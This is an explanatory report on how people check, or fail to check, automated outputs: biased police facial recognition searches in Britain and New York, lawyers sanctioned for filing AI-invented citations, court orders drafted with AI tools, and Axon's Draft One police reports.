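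That December, the government released tests showing that the algorithm used on the national police database was biased. According to *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, the police were confident that existing training and practices protected the public from the bias. That meant they were relying on operators and investigators to catch the software's mistakes. Because the issue was important, the government asked HMICFRS to inspect.

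HMICFRS published its findings on retrospective facial recognition (RFR), the search of stored images, on 11 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a news article based on the Guardian's coverage, quotes the central finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence" or that they had to make further enquiries before acting. Others did not always make enough enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a result that they took inappropriate action.

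These findings undermine the police response to the bias tests. Human review can protect people from a biased algorithm only if the reviewers know they are supposed to doubt it. An investigator who thinks a match is evidence will pass on the software's errors, and the inspectors confirmed that these errors still affect people from ethnic minorities more often.

Users also submitted blurred images and images containing several faces, which made reliable matches less likely. Police did not always log their searches, so a person could become a suspect without any record of why.

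The quoted findings show that a rule written for every force had not reached some of the investigators meant to follow it. They do not show how common the misunderstanding was, since "some investigators" could mean a handful or a large minority. The cause looks different from the one in St. Louis, where the policy carried an explicit warning and the detective went ahead anyway. Training could help an investigator who does not know the rule, but it will do less for one who knows it and has no other leads.

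Ben Russell, the National Police Chiefs' Council lead on facial recognition, said police remained committed to using the technology responsibly and were pleased that the inspectors had recognised its "exciting possibilities". A week before the report, the government had promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Data protection auditors had already called for better record keeping and staff training, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

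### Unreviewed searches in New York

New York's written procedure includes more checks than most of the arrests described above seem to have involved, but an official inquiry found that police often skipped one of them, a supervisor's review. The department's Intelligence Division ran about 26,000 facial recognition analyses in 2025, about a third of them without that review. CaraComp took these figures from the local news site Patch. The news coverage is based on a report that the police inspector general at the city's Department of Investigation released on 17 November 2026.

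The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* gives a more balanced summary of that report. The inspector general found that the police largely complied with a city law requiring them to publish their surveillance policies, but found gaps in training, oversight and record keeping. The inspector general made 17 recommendations, and a police spokesperson said the department was reviewing the report.

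About 8,700 searches lacked a supervisor's review, but they did not necessarily produce 8,700 unchecked suspects. Under the 2026 policy, a supervisor does the final review of a candidate whom the analysts have chosen, and some searches produce no candidate. The harm the missing reviews could have done depends on how many of those searches sent a name to a detective.

Investigators also reportedly broke policy by searching with photographs of celebrities in place of the culprit's. The software looks for people who resemble the celebrity, so a close match may have little to do with the culprit. Supervisors might have caught this if they had reviewed the searches.

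The Legal Aid Society's *NYPD POST Act Violations* (2025), a complaint from an organisation that provides public defenders, describes another way police get around the procedure. When the NYPD's main facial recognition unit finds no match in its photographs, a unit in the Intelligence Division runs its own search and finds a possible match.

A second search can find a culprit whom the first one missed, but its candidates are less likely to be right. In the invented example with a million faces, the culprit is in the database in 50 of every 100 cases, and the first search finds 45 of them. The culprit is in the database in only five of the remaining 55 cases. If a different program with the same error rates searches the same photographs, it will produce about 55 false candidates and between four and five true ones, so only about 8% of its candidates will be right. A search of different photographs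 might do better, because the culprit could be among the new faces. The 2026 policy allows searches outside the department's own photographs only if three senior officials approve the particular case.

The policy also states that the NYPD has never arrested anyone based solely on facial recognition results. Yet the Legal Aid Society has seen seven wrongful arrests involving the technology in five years. In one case, police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 for public lewdness in Manhattan. Williams, who is 6 feet 2 inches tall, said police were looking for a man who was 5 feet 6 inches. Police held him for two days. His lawyer said prosecutors continued the case after the defence showed them evidence that he had been nowhere near the scene.

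Both claims could be true because of the word "solely". If a witness picks the candidate from a line-up, the arrest no longer depends on the match alone, even though the witness may only have confirmed the resemblance that the software found. The policy's rules of use require "corroborating evidence" but do not specify whether a line-up choice is enough. A stricter rule would require evidence that does not depend on the suspect's face, such as the body measurements that could have been taken in Williams's case.

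### Detroit's rule and the unknown rate of wrongful arrests

Detroit adopted a stricter rule after its wrongful arrest of Robert Williams. In a settlement announced in June 2024, the city paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that officers must collect independent evidence about a suspect found through facial recognition before they seek an arrest warrant. Requiring the evidence at that stage prevents detectives from postponing the check until the suspect is in jail. The rule would still be weak if officers could count a line-up based on the match as independent evidence.

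It is hard to tell how many wrongful arrests a rule like this prevents, because nobody knows how many there were before it. Police and prosecutors rarely reveal that they have used facial recognition, and a defendant who doesn't know about a match has little reason to challenge it. When the Post published its investigation, only seven states had laws that explicitly required disclosure.

The known cases came to light partly through luck. Gatlin's public defender distrusted the police account and researched the technology, and Sawyer's wife tracked down the witness. Someone with no alibi and an overworked lawyer might plead guilty to get out of jail, and the case would then look like a success for the software. The Legal Aid Society's seven cases in one city nearly match the eight the Post found nationwide, which suggests that the national count was far too low.

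The number of correct arrests is just as uncertain. If police had made 10,000 arrests after face matches and the eight known wrongful arrests were the only ones, the error rate would be 0.08%. If only one wrongful arrest in 50 became public, there would have been 400, and the rate would be 4%. The eight known cases fit both rates equally well. They also cannot show whether wrongful arrests are more common after a face match than after an ordinary tip or a witness's description. A police chief would need that comparison to decide whether to keep the technology.

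A police force could estimate the rate by logging every search, recording what other evidence officers had at the time of each arrest, and having outsiders re-examine a random sample of the cases, including those that ended in guilty pleas. The gaps that inspectors found in British and New York records would make such a review hard.

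## Lawyers who file AI-generated text without checking it

Professional rules let lawyers draft with AI if they verify the result before filing it. A lawyer can check a citation just by looking up the case, which is easier than testing a face match, where a detective has to find new evidence. Even so, courts have caught hundreds of lawyers citing invented cases or misdescribing real ones.

### The duty to verify

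In US federal trial courts, a lawyer must sign every filing. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the legal claims. The rule long predates language models and applies however the lawyer produced the text.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) explains how lawyers' existing duties apply to generative AI. The appropriate amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI [generative AI] tool and the specific task", according to a passage quoted by Vaquill (2026), a company that sells data on US law. Under the opinion, managers of law firms must also set clear policies on the use of generative AI.

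The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, is stricter. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), three judges wrote that whoever signs a filing must read the authorities it cites, whether a person or a machine wrote the draft. A lawyer who doesn't breaks the rules "at the point of signing and filing", not by using AI. The English High Court took a similar position in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), where it held that lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work.

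The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a rule requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its text. The court dropped the proposal after many commenters said existing rules already required accuracy, Chief Judge Elrod wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026).

### How a model invents or misdescribes a case

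A US case citation lists the two parties, the volume and page of a series of law reports, the court and the year in a strict format. A language model can fill in each part with something plausible without looking anything up. One invented case in *LNU v. Blanche* was "Eduardo v. Garland, 28 F.4th 742 (9th Cir. 2022)". It looks real because people who challenge deportation orders in court name the attorney general as the opposing party, and in 2022 that was Merrick Garland.

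Elrod traces such inventions to how developers build and train models, citing an article in which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argued that training and testing usually reward a guess more than an admission of uncertainty. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Judge Bush (2026) quotes a warning that models are most likely to invent authorities when few or no real ones support what the lawyer has asked for. A lawyer with a weak argument is therefore more likely to receive a fake case, and has more reason to welcome it.

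Research tools built for lawyers reduce the problem by searching a database of real decisions and passing the relevant text to the model, which writes an answer from it. The retrieved cases exist, but the model can still misread them, for example by presenting an argument the court rejected as the court's conclusion. When Magesh and colleagues tested such tools in 2024, one leading product gave false or unsupported answers to 17% of the questions and another to 33%. The Ninth Circuit judges knew of no newer independent figures, though they noted that the tools may have improved.

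Because judges often quote each other, AI tools can also credit a quotation to the wrong case. According to the legal news site Above the Law, a lawyer named Guyer explained a false quotation by saying that the AI had credited the words "make a mockery of the law" to the Supreme Court's *Bostock* decision, when they came from a case cited in *Bostock*.

Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, ran a more recent test on whole briefs. It found in 2026 that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client did not need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Hicks (2026) describes the test in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, written for the Free Law Project, a nonprofit whose case collection Harvey used. None of these errors involves an invented case, and each can look like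 ordinary legal writing.

Hicks matches each kind of error with a check that can find it.

| Error | Check that can find it |
|---|---|
| A case that does not exist | Looking up the citation in a case database |
| A real case that does not support the point | Reading the case carefully |
| A real case that a later court has overturned or set aside | A citator, which tracks what later courts did with a decision |
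| A concession or omission that hurts the client | Review by a lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Software can do the first check and much of the third. The other two take a lawyer's time.

### What checking costs

Suppose an AI draft saves a lawyer four hours and contains 20 citations. If finding and reading the relevant part of each case takes 12 minutes, checking all of them takes 20 × 12 = 240 minutes, or four hours, which cancels the saving. A lawyer who wrote the brief by hand would have read the cases along the way, so part of the time the draft appears to save is time for reading that the rules require anyway.

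If 2% of citations are bad and errors occur independently, a filing with 20 citations has about a 33% chance of containing at least one bad citation (1 − 0.98²⁰). A lawyer may still feel safe skipping the check because the error rate per citation is low.

A more accurate AI tool makes errors in each brief less likely, but it also weakens lawyers' habit of checking. If one citation in 1,000 is bad and each draft has 20 citations, about 2% of drafts contain an error, so a lawyer sees roughly 50 clean drafts for every faulty one. A lawyer who files 50 such drafts a year without checking them still has a 63% chance of filing at least one bad citation that year.

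Partial checks save time but miss many errors. If looking up a citation takes one minute, the lawyer can confirm in 20 minutes that all 20 cases exist. But if half of the bad citations are to invented cases and the other half misdescribe real ones, this check only lowers the chance of an error in the brief from 33% to 18%. Reading five of the cases at random takes an hour and, if the brief has one bad citation, has a one-in-four chance of finding it.

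In practice, bad citations often cluster in the same draft. If they always came five to a draft, the same 2% average would affect only 8% of drafts. A lawyer who read five random cases cited in one of those drafts would have an 81% chance of finding at least one error. Finding one bad citation is therefore a good reason to check all the others.

### What Charlotin's database counts

Most of the figures on these errors come from one researcher, Damien Charlotin, who teaches at the business school HEC Paris. He began collecting court decisions on AI hallucinations in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Hicks reports that most involve people representing themselves, while more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

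Charlotin includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds, or implies, that a party relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions in which the alleged use of AI was not confirmed. An entry need not involve a penalty. In October 2026, Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving lawyers, of which only 116 recorded a professional sanction.

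The database cannot provide an error rate because it omits bad citations that nobody noticed or that a judge noticed but did not write about, and because nobody knows how many filings lawyers have drafted with AI. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* divided an earlier count by all US cases filed since the start of 2023 and got about one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. But Clio, which sells software to law firms, had to include cases in which nobody used AI, and it counted only documented errors, so the figure does not measure how often AI-assisted briefs are wrong.

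Sobel, Liu and Park examined millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid case citations, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). One explanation they offer is that people also make many citation errors, which could hide a fair number of invented cases. The finding counters talk of an epidemic, but the data end before 2026, and a search for invalid citations would miss a real case cited for something it never decided.

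Coverage outside the United States is less complete because court records are harder to obtain. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026.

### From invented cases to misused ones

The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca* in New York. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty over a brief that cited seven cases ChatGPT had made up. The brief named a real judge as a member of the panel that had supposedly decided one of them. Fake cases are easy to expose because anyone who looks for the opinion won't find it.

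By February 2026, Elrod wrote, the problem often involved false quotations and statements of law attributed to real cases. In *Fletcher*, the lawyer Heather Hersh filed a reply brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. In one misstatement, Hersh claimed that an earlier decision had reversed a sanction when it had upheld one. The Fifth Circuit fined her $2,500.

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) is a clearer example, because every authority the judges questioned was real. The court had appointed Steven Howe to represent a man challenging the longer sentence he received for leading others in drug trafficking. A member of Howe's staff uploaded the trial documents to CoCounsel, an AI product from the legal research company Westlaw, to create a first draft. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours. The judges' first clue that AI had been used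 was the name of the file he submitted, "CoCounsel Skill Results".

Three quotations in the brief did not appear in the sources it cited. The brief also claimed that an earlier case, *United States v. Washington*, had reversed the kind of sentence increase at issue, when the court had upheld it. Checking that the cited authorities existed would not have exposed these errors, because the authorities were real. Reading the three sources would have taken 36 minutes at the pace in the invented example, a tenth of the time Howe spent on the draft. He apparently concentrated on the brief's argument and trusted its sources.

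Howe admitted all this promptly. The court still refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait while a new lawyer prepared new briefs.

### Lawyers' explanations

Other lawyers were less frank. In *LNU v. Blanche*, Mike Singh Sethi signed a brief that cited two nonexistent cases. He told the court that the citations were typing errors and that "Eduardo v. Garland" should have been *Udo v. Garland*, a real case in a different volume. His colleague William Rounds told the judges three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded that somebody might have. Both later accepted that AI had probably produced the errors. The court fined each $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months, mainly because of the false explanations.

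Hersh blamed the false quotations on "publicly available versions of the cases", but the Fifth Circuit's judges searched the free websites Hersh named and found none of the quotations there. In *Whiting*, the Sixth Circuit ordered two lawyers to say whether they had used AI to write briefs containing more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations. The lawyers replied that the order was void because the clerk had signed it. The court ordered them to pay $15,000 each, plus their opponents' legal fees and double costs. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) points out that the court never found that AI was responsible. *Whiting* is therefore evidence about unread citations more than about AI.

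Some lawyers say they misunderstood what their AI tool did. An outside lawyer for the insurer State Farm said she believed her AI platform was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations, according to Brinsa in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*. The platform did neither, and nonexistent authorities appeared across eight filings. Lawyers can also, evidently, rely on AI without deciding to use it. In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search, according to the report quoted by guestposter (2026) in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*.

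Lawyers have a strong motive to present carelessness as confusion, so these accounts are weak evidence of why they did not check. Making such excuses may even be a mistake. Belanger (2025) reviewed 23 cases in *You won’t believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* and found that judges often described admitting the use of AI as the simplest way to reduce a penalty.

Some lawyers seem not to read the cases they cite even after an opponent exposes an error. In a Delaware dispute over legal fees, a lawyer admitted using AI to revise a brief without verifying its citations, then filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*). In a New York foreclosure appeal, a lawyer whose first brief cited six nonexistent cases cited more while defending it, bringing the total to 23 (New York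 State Bar Association, *Beyond the Mirage*).

### Supervisors and opponents who did not check

Several people often work on a brief before a lawyer files it. At Sethi's firm, unlicensed law graduates wrote the legal arguments and found the cases. Sethi and Rounds told the court that they "do not normally vet citations" when reviewing these drafts. The firm had banned AI and told the graduates to check their own citations, and the two lawyers said that because of the ban, they had not suspected AI use. The ban gave them false reassurance, but reading the cases would have protected them whether or not the graduates obeyed it. The firm has since hired a licensed lawyer to read the drafts.

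Judges usually punish the person who signed the filing, but they have begun to look at supervisors too. In April 2026, a federal judge in California fined a lawyer mainly for failing to oversee a colleague who had filed fabricated citations, a penalty that Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) describes as rare. A Delaware judge was more lenient with a local lawyer who had received a faulty brief at the last minute and took responsibility for it. The judge found that the local lawyer had broken professional rules but fined only the other two lawyers, $3,000 each, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

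An analysis of 114 US cases published by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, found that 90% of the firms involved were small or solo practices. Lawyers in these practices have fewer colleagues to catch a mistake and perhaps less access to paid research tools. But the figure does not show that they make errors at a higher rate than large firms, because the analysis could not compare how many AI-assisted briefs each group files.

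The opposing side has the best reason to look for false citations, and it sometimes finds them. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the plaintiff noticed that a government lawyer's brief contained fabricated quotations and misrepresented cases, and the court agreed. In *Whiting*, the judges learned of the false citations from a footnote in the city's brief. In *LNU v. Blanche*, however, the government's lawyers answered Sethi's brief without pointing out that two of the cases it cited did not exist.

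In a fee dispute in Mississippi, both sides filed citations that AI had invented. Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case in June 2026, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

When a lawyer files a brief without reading it, other people also have to do the checking. In the invented example, the lawyer saves four hours by skipping the check, but the opponent and the court must then spend up to four hours each. In *Whiting*, the judges had to verify every citation themselves. If nobody checks, a false statement of law can end up in the judge's order.

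### Whether sanctions deter

The database's American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, by Vaquill's count, and reached 361 by early October 2026. Judges fined lawyers and publicised the danger throughout that period. Bush concluded that smaller fines "have plainly been inadequate" and cited the steady stream of new cases as the reason for setting the fines in *Whiting* at $15,000.

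The rising count does not prove that sanctions failed, because lawyers were also using AI more. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. The number of recorded cases, *C*, depends on four things:

*C* = *N* × *u* × *e* × *d*.

*N* is the number of AI-assisted filings, *u* is the share that nobody checks properly, *e* is the share of those that contain a hallucination, and *d* is the share of these that a court notices and writes about. Sanctions are supposed to lower *u*, but the database records only *C*, which can rise while *u* falls.

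The count has since fallen. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, including cases involving people without lawyers. By late November he had logged 117 for the fourth quarter, a pace of about 200 for the whole quarter. If AI-assisted filings had doubled between the first and third quarters, the other three factors together would have had to fall by 59% to produce the third-quarter count.

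Charlotin mainly credits better AI models, which lower *e*. Sanctions may have helped by making lawyers check more, but the figures do not show how much each contributed. Less encouragingly, *d* may have fallen, because judges and opponents are less likely to notice a misdescribed case than an invented one. The latest counts may also be incomplete, since court decisions can take time to reach the database and often concern briefs from the year before.

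Fines of the usual size are a weak deterrent on their own. Suppose the four hours saved by not checking are worth $1,200 to a lawyer. In the American lawyer cases where Vaquill found a dollar amount, the median was $3,000. With a 33% chance of a bad citation, the expected fine is about $1,000 even if courts catch every faulty brief, which is less than the $1,200 saved. A $15,000 fine would outweigh the saving if courts caught about one faulty brief in four. Lawyers also risk suspension, lost clients and public embarrassment, which probably matter more than the money to many of them.

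Some lawyers repeat the offence even after a warning. In April 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised not to cite made-up cases again and then did so "at the end of the very next sentence", according to a justice quoted in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. Another federal judge had warned Hersh in 2025 about reckless conduct. So sanctions do not deter everyone, but the records don't include lawyers who began reading their citations after hearing about *Mata*.

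Judges have also considered lawyers' honesty when setting penalties. The Fifth and Ninth Circuits wrote that Hersh, Sethi and Rounds might have received lesser sanctions if they had been open about using AI. This gives lawyers a reason to confess after filing a false citation, but little reason to check beforehand.

Raising the chance of detection may work better than raising the fines. The Free Law Project offers software that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its database. If courts ran a similar check on each brief as it arrived, lawyers who knew this would have little reason to leave in an invented case. But the check would not have flagged Howe's brief, because *Washington* is a real case, and only someone who read it would learn that the court had upheld the sentence increase.

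## Court orders and police reports drafted with AI

An opponent and a judge have a chance to catch a false statement in a lawyer's brief before it does much harm, but one in a judge's order can take effect as soon as the order reaches the docket, the court's official record of the case. Police reports also affect cases from the start, because prosecutors use them to decide on charges and judges use them to decide on warrants.

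Judges' staff now use language models to draft some court orders, and police officers use them to draft some reports. The intended process is similar for both. The software produces a draft, an official reviews and signs it, and later readers take the signature as proof of the review. But the signature doesn't show how much of the draft the official checked.

### How American federal judges use AI

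*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey emailed to 502 judges, chosen at random from 1,738 federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeal judges. In December 2025, 112 replied. Of those who replied, about 62% had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily.

Legal research was the judges' most common use of AI, at 30%, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%. Only two judges (1.8%) used it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. The same share used it to "make decisions".

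But judges may not know how much their staff use AI. They reported somewhat more AI use by others in their chambers than by themselves, and a few said they didn't know. Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to miss their staff's use of AI than to report use that didn't happen. One judge described a clerk who wrote a memo without AI and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one too. Ten of the 11 cases in the AI version were fake.

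The judges' rules for the people who work for them varied widely.

| Rule on AI use in chambers | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Permitted and encouraged | 7.4% |
| Permitted | 25.9% |
| Discouraged but not formally prohibited | 17.6% |
| Formally prohibited | 20.4% |
| No official policy | 24.1% |

These categories make the rules look more different than they are, and a judge's chambers that permits AI may work in much the same way as one that prohibits it. According to comments that LawNext quotes, one judge who permitted AI had a firm policy against using it to generate orders or opinions, while another who prohibited AI let clerks use it for research on Westlaw.

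Fifteen judges who had reported using a listed tool, three of them weekly, said in response to a later question that they did not use AI in their work. They may have used it too rarely to think it counted, or may not regard a feature of a familiar research service as AI.

The low response rate is a bigger problem. The survey's margin of error of about nine percentage points covers only random sampling error, not the possibility that judges who replied differ from those who didn't. Of the 502 judges in the sample, 69 are known to have used AI and 390 did not reply. The true share in the sample would be 14% if none of those 390 had used AI and 91% if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but the 62% figure is reliable only if the judges who didn't reply resemble those who did. Only six appeal judges replied, far too few to describe appeal courts.

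On 31 July 2025, 11 days after a judge in Mississippi issued the best-known faulty order, the federal judiciary sent interim advice on AI to all judges and staff. It advised them to verify everything an AI tool produces and not to delegate core judicial functions to it, according to a letter from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025). It also reminded them that they remain accountable for work done with AI. But these were recommendations, and 45.5% of the surveyed judges said court administrators had not offered them any AI training.

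### Judge Wingate's restraining order

In *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, teachers, students and others challenged a 2025 Mississippi law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and universities. On 20 July 2025, federal judge Henry Wingate issued an emergency temporary restraining order blocking the law.

Much of the order described a different case from the one before the court. It listed 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties, including the Mississippi Library Association, and two defendants whom nobody had sued in those roles. Arrington (2026) reports in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* that the order attributed to the law four phrases that do not appear in it, including "critical race theory". The order also relied on sworn declarations from four people who appear nowhere in the record and may not exist.

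Wingate later explained how this had happened in a letter to the courts' Administrative Office (Wingate, 2025). A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search and writing tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the docket. Drafts in Wingate's chambers normally went through several reviews, including a citation check, but this early draft reached the docket without them. Wingate called the cause "a lapse in human oversight".

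That explanation fits the first order better than its replacement. The state's lawyers pointed out errors on 22 July, and the court substituted a corrected version the next day. Wingate's chambers had good reason by then to check the text closely, yet the new order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 appeal court decision. Mississippi Today searched for the case that month and could not find it. A clerk who looked up the citation would have discovered the problem within minutes, so posting the wrong file was not the only failure.

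The court also made the mistake hard to trace. It removed the original order from the docket and gave the replacement the same date, 20 July. The state asked the court to restore the original, arguing that the appeal court would need a complete record. Wingate refused and described the errors as "clerical". A federal rule lets judges correct clerical mistakes, and ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations* quotes Wingate as saying that the correction fell "squarely within this principle".

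Invented witnesses are not a clerical error in the way a misspelt name is, because a judge is supposed to grant emergency relief based on evidence. In his letter, Wingate defended the term by arguing that the mistakes did not affect the core legal reasoning or the outcome. He gave a better reason for removing the order, which was that people without lawyers might cite it in later cases. But the court could have marked the order as withdrawn and kept it publicly available.

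Wingate disclosed the use of AI only after Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to him about the errors on 6 October 2025 (Grassley, 2025). The committee also wanted the original order restored to the docket, according to its press release *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Wingate replied two weeks later, three months after the order, and declined to restore it.

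### The Fifth Circuit's decision

In August 2025, Wingate issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked parts of the law until a final ruling. Mississippi appealed to the Fifth Circuit. Ten days before the hearing, the appeals court told the lawyers to be ready to discuss whether a different judge should take over the case because of the AI errors.

*Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban* (Vance and Bose, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyer, Rob McDuff, conceded at the hearing that the errors were serious but argued that "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the order. A judge can reach a decision independently and still sign a bad explanation of it. But the written explanation is the main evidence that the judge considered the case. If it describes invented parties and witnesses, an appeals court has little reason to assume that the judge considered the real ones.

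On 22 October 2026, in case No. 25-60496, the Fifth Circuit vacated (cancelled) the injunction and ordered the district's chief judge to reassign the case to another judge. Judge Jerry Smith's opinion called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least". The judges described reassignment as an extraordinary power that they rarely use, but found that the case met both of the circuit's tests for it. Smith wrote that they were "lucky" the state had attached a copy of the original order to a later filing, because Wingate had removed the order from public view.

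The ruling does not mean that an AI error automatically cancels an order. Wingate's restraining order and the injunction were separate documents, and the restraining order came first, according to ABC News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (2026). The majority also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent, according to Robinson's *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (2026). The judges did not decide whether the Mississippi law is constitutional. One of the three, Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which vacated the injunction and reassigned the case, so the harsh criticism came from the other two.

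Smith also suggested that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law to suit a policy agenda. This was speculation, since Wingate had acknowledged AI use only in the July order. But once readers know that a court issued one order containing unchecked AI text, they may start to doubt whose reasoning they are reading in its other orders.

Lawyers who file invented citations may face fines or suspension. Judge Wingate no longer has the case, but he received no sanction. The plaintiffs, whom his order was meant to protect, lost their injunction and must argue for a new one before a judge who does not know the case, although they had nothing to do with the clerk's draft.

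### Judge Neals and the intern

A New Jersey case from the same summer began with a ban on AI. On 30 June 2025, federal judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss a lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. A lawyer then wrote to the court about errors in the opinion. According to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, the opinion said judges had denied motions to dismiss in three earlier cases when they had granted them, and it attributed many quotations to decisions that did not contain them. Neals withdrew the opinion.

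A law school intern had used ChatGPT for the research. Neals told the Administrative Office that the intern had acted "without authorization, without disclosure", and against both chambers and law school policy. FedScoop reports that the chambers policy had been verbal until then.

The ban may have falsely reassured Neals, as a law firm's ban on AI did the lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche*. But anyone who looked up the three cases would have seen that their outcomes were misstated.

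Both judges tightened their procedures afterwards. Neals put the ban in writing and added several levels of review, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently, and staff must print each cited case and attach it to the final version.

Printing the cases is a clever rule because nobody can print a case that does not exist, so it would have exposed *Cousins*. But it would not have revealed the invented plaintiffs or witnesses, because those errors concerned the court's own file. The second clerk can find them only by comparing the draft with the complaint and the evidence.

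A second reviewer also helps less if each relies on the other. Suppose a draft contains 100 errors and a careful clerk catches 80% of them. An equally careful second clerk would catch 16 of the remaining 20, leaving four. But if the second clerk assumes the first has already done the work and catches only 20% of what remains, 16 errors reach the judge.

Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that Neals's ban disappointed judges and law professors who think courts gain more by learning to use AI. The two cases do not settle that argument, because AI errors got through both in chambers that banned it and in chambers where a clerk used it for drafting. In each case, the side that lost the ruling found the mistakes. The winning side has little reason to look for them, and a losing party without a lawyer may not know how.

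### Colombia's ruling on a judge who disclosed ChatGPT

Neither American order disclosed that AI had contributed to it. By contrast, Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, had included his questions to ChatGPT and its answers in a January 2023 judgment. He was deciding an appeal about whether a health insurer had to cover an autistic child's treatment without charging fees, and he ruled for the child. One of his questions was whether autistic minors are exempt from fees for their therapies, which was close to the legal issue in the case.

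Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the judgment in ruling T-323 of 2024. It found no violation of due process, because Padilla had reached the decision through his own legal reasoning before turning to ChatGPT. The court held that judges may use AI for support but not to replace their reasoning. Judges must also be open about using it and verify what it produces. The court ordered the body that administers Colombia's judiciary to issue guidelines.

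The ruling gives judges a clear principle, but outsiders can rarely test whether a judge followed it, because only the judge knows whether the decision came before the chatbot's answer. Eric Loomis's sentencing judge similarly said the sentence would have been the same without the COMPAS score, and nobody could check that either. Disclosure at least lets the parties see what the judge read and challenge it if it is wrong.

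Whether a judge or a language model reasons through a case first would matter less if both tended to reach the same conclusions. Posner and Saran (2025) tested this in *Judge AI* by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in a simulated war crimes case that other researchers had earlier given to American federal judges. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant was and in whether precedent favoured him. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges' decisions, while precedent influenced the model's.

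A judge who adopted a model's draft might therefore change the outcome as well as the wording. Some people would welcome that, since judges are supposed to follow precedent. The experiment covered only one case and a model that is now old, and no judge in it saw a draft from the model. It cannot show how often judges would keep a draft's conclusion when they would have reached a different one alone.

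### How Draft One writes a police report

Police officers have a stronger incentive than judges to let software write for them, because they write reports on almost every shift. In 2024, Axon, which makes Tasers and many police body cameras, launched Draft One to write these reports. It transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a report in the usual style.

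Draft One, as launched, works from audio alone. If a man reaches for his waistband and nobody mentions it, the draft will not include it. The product leaves bracketed gaps where the officer should add such details, and the officer must fill in or delete them before submitting the report. The officer then confirms having reviewed the text.

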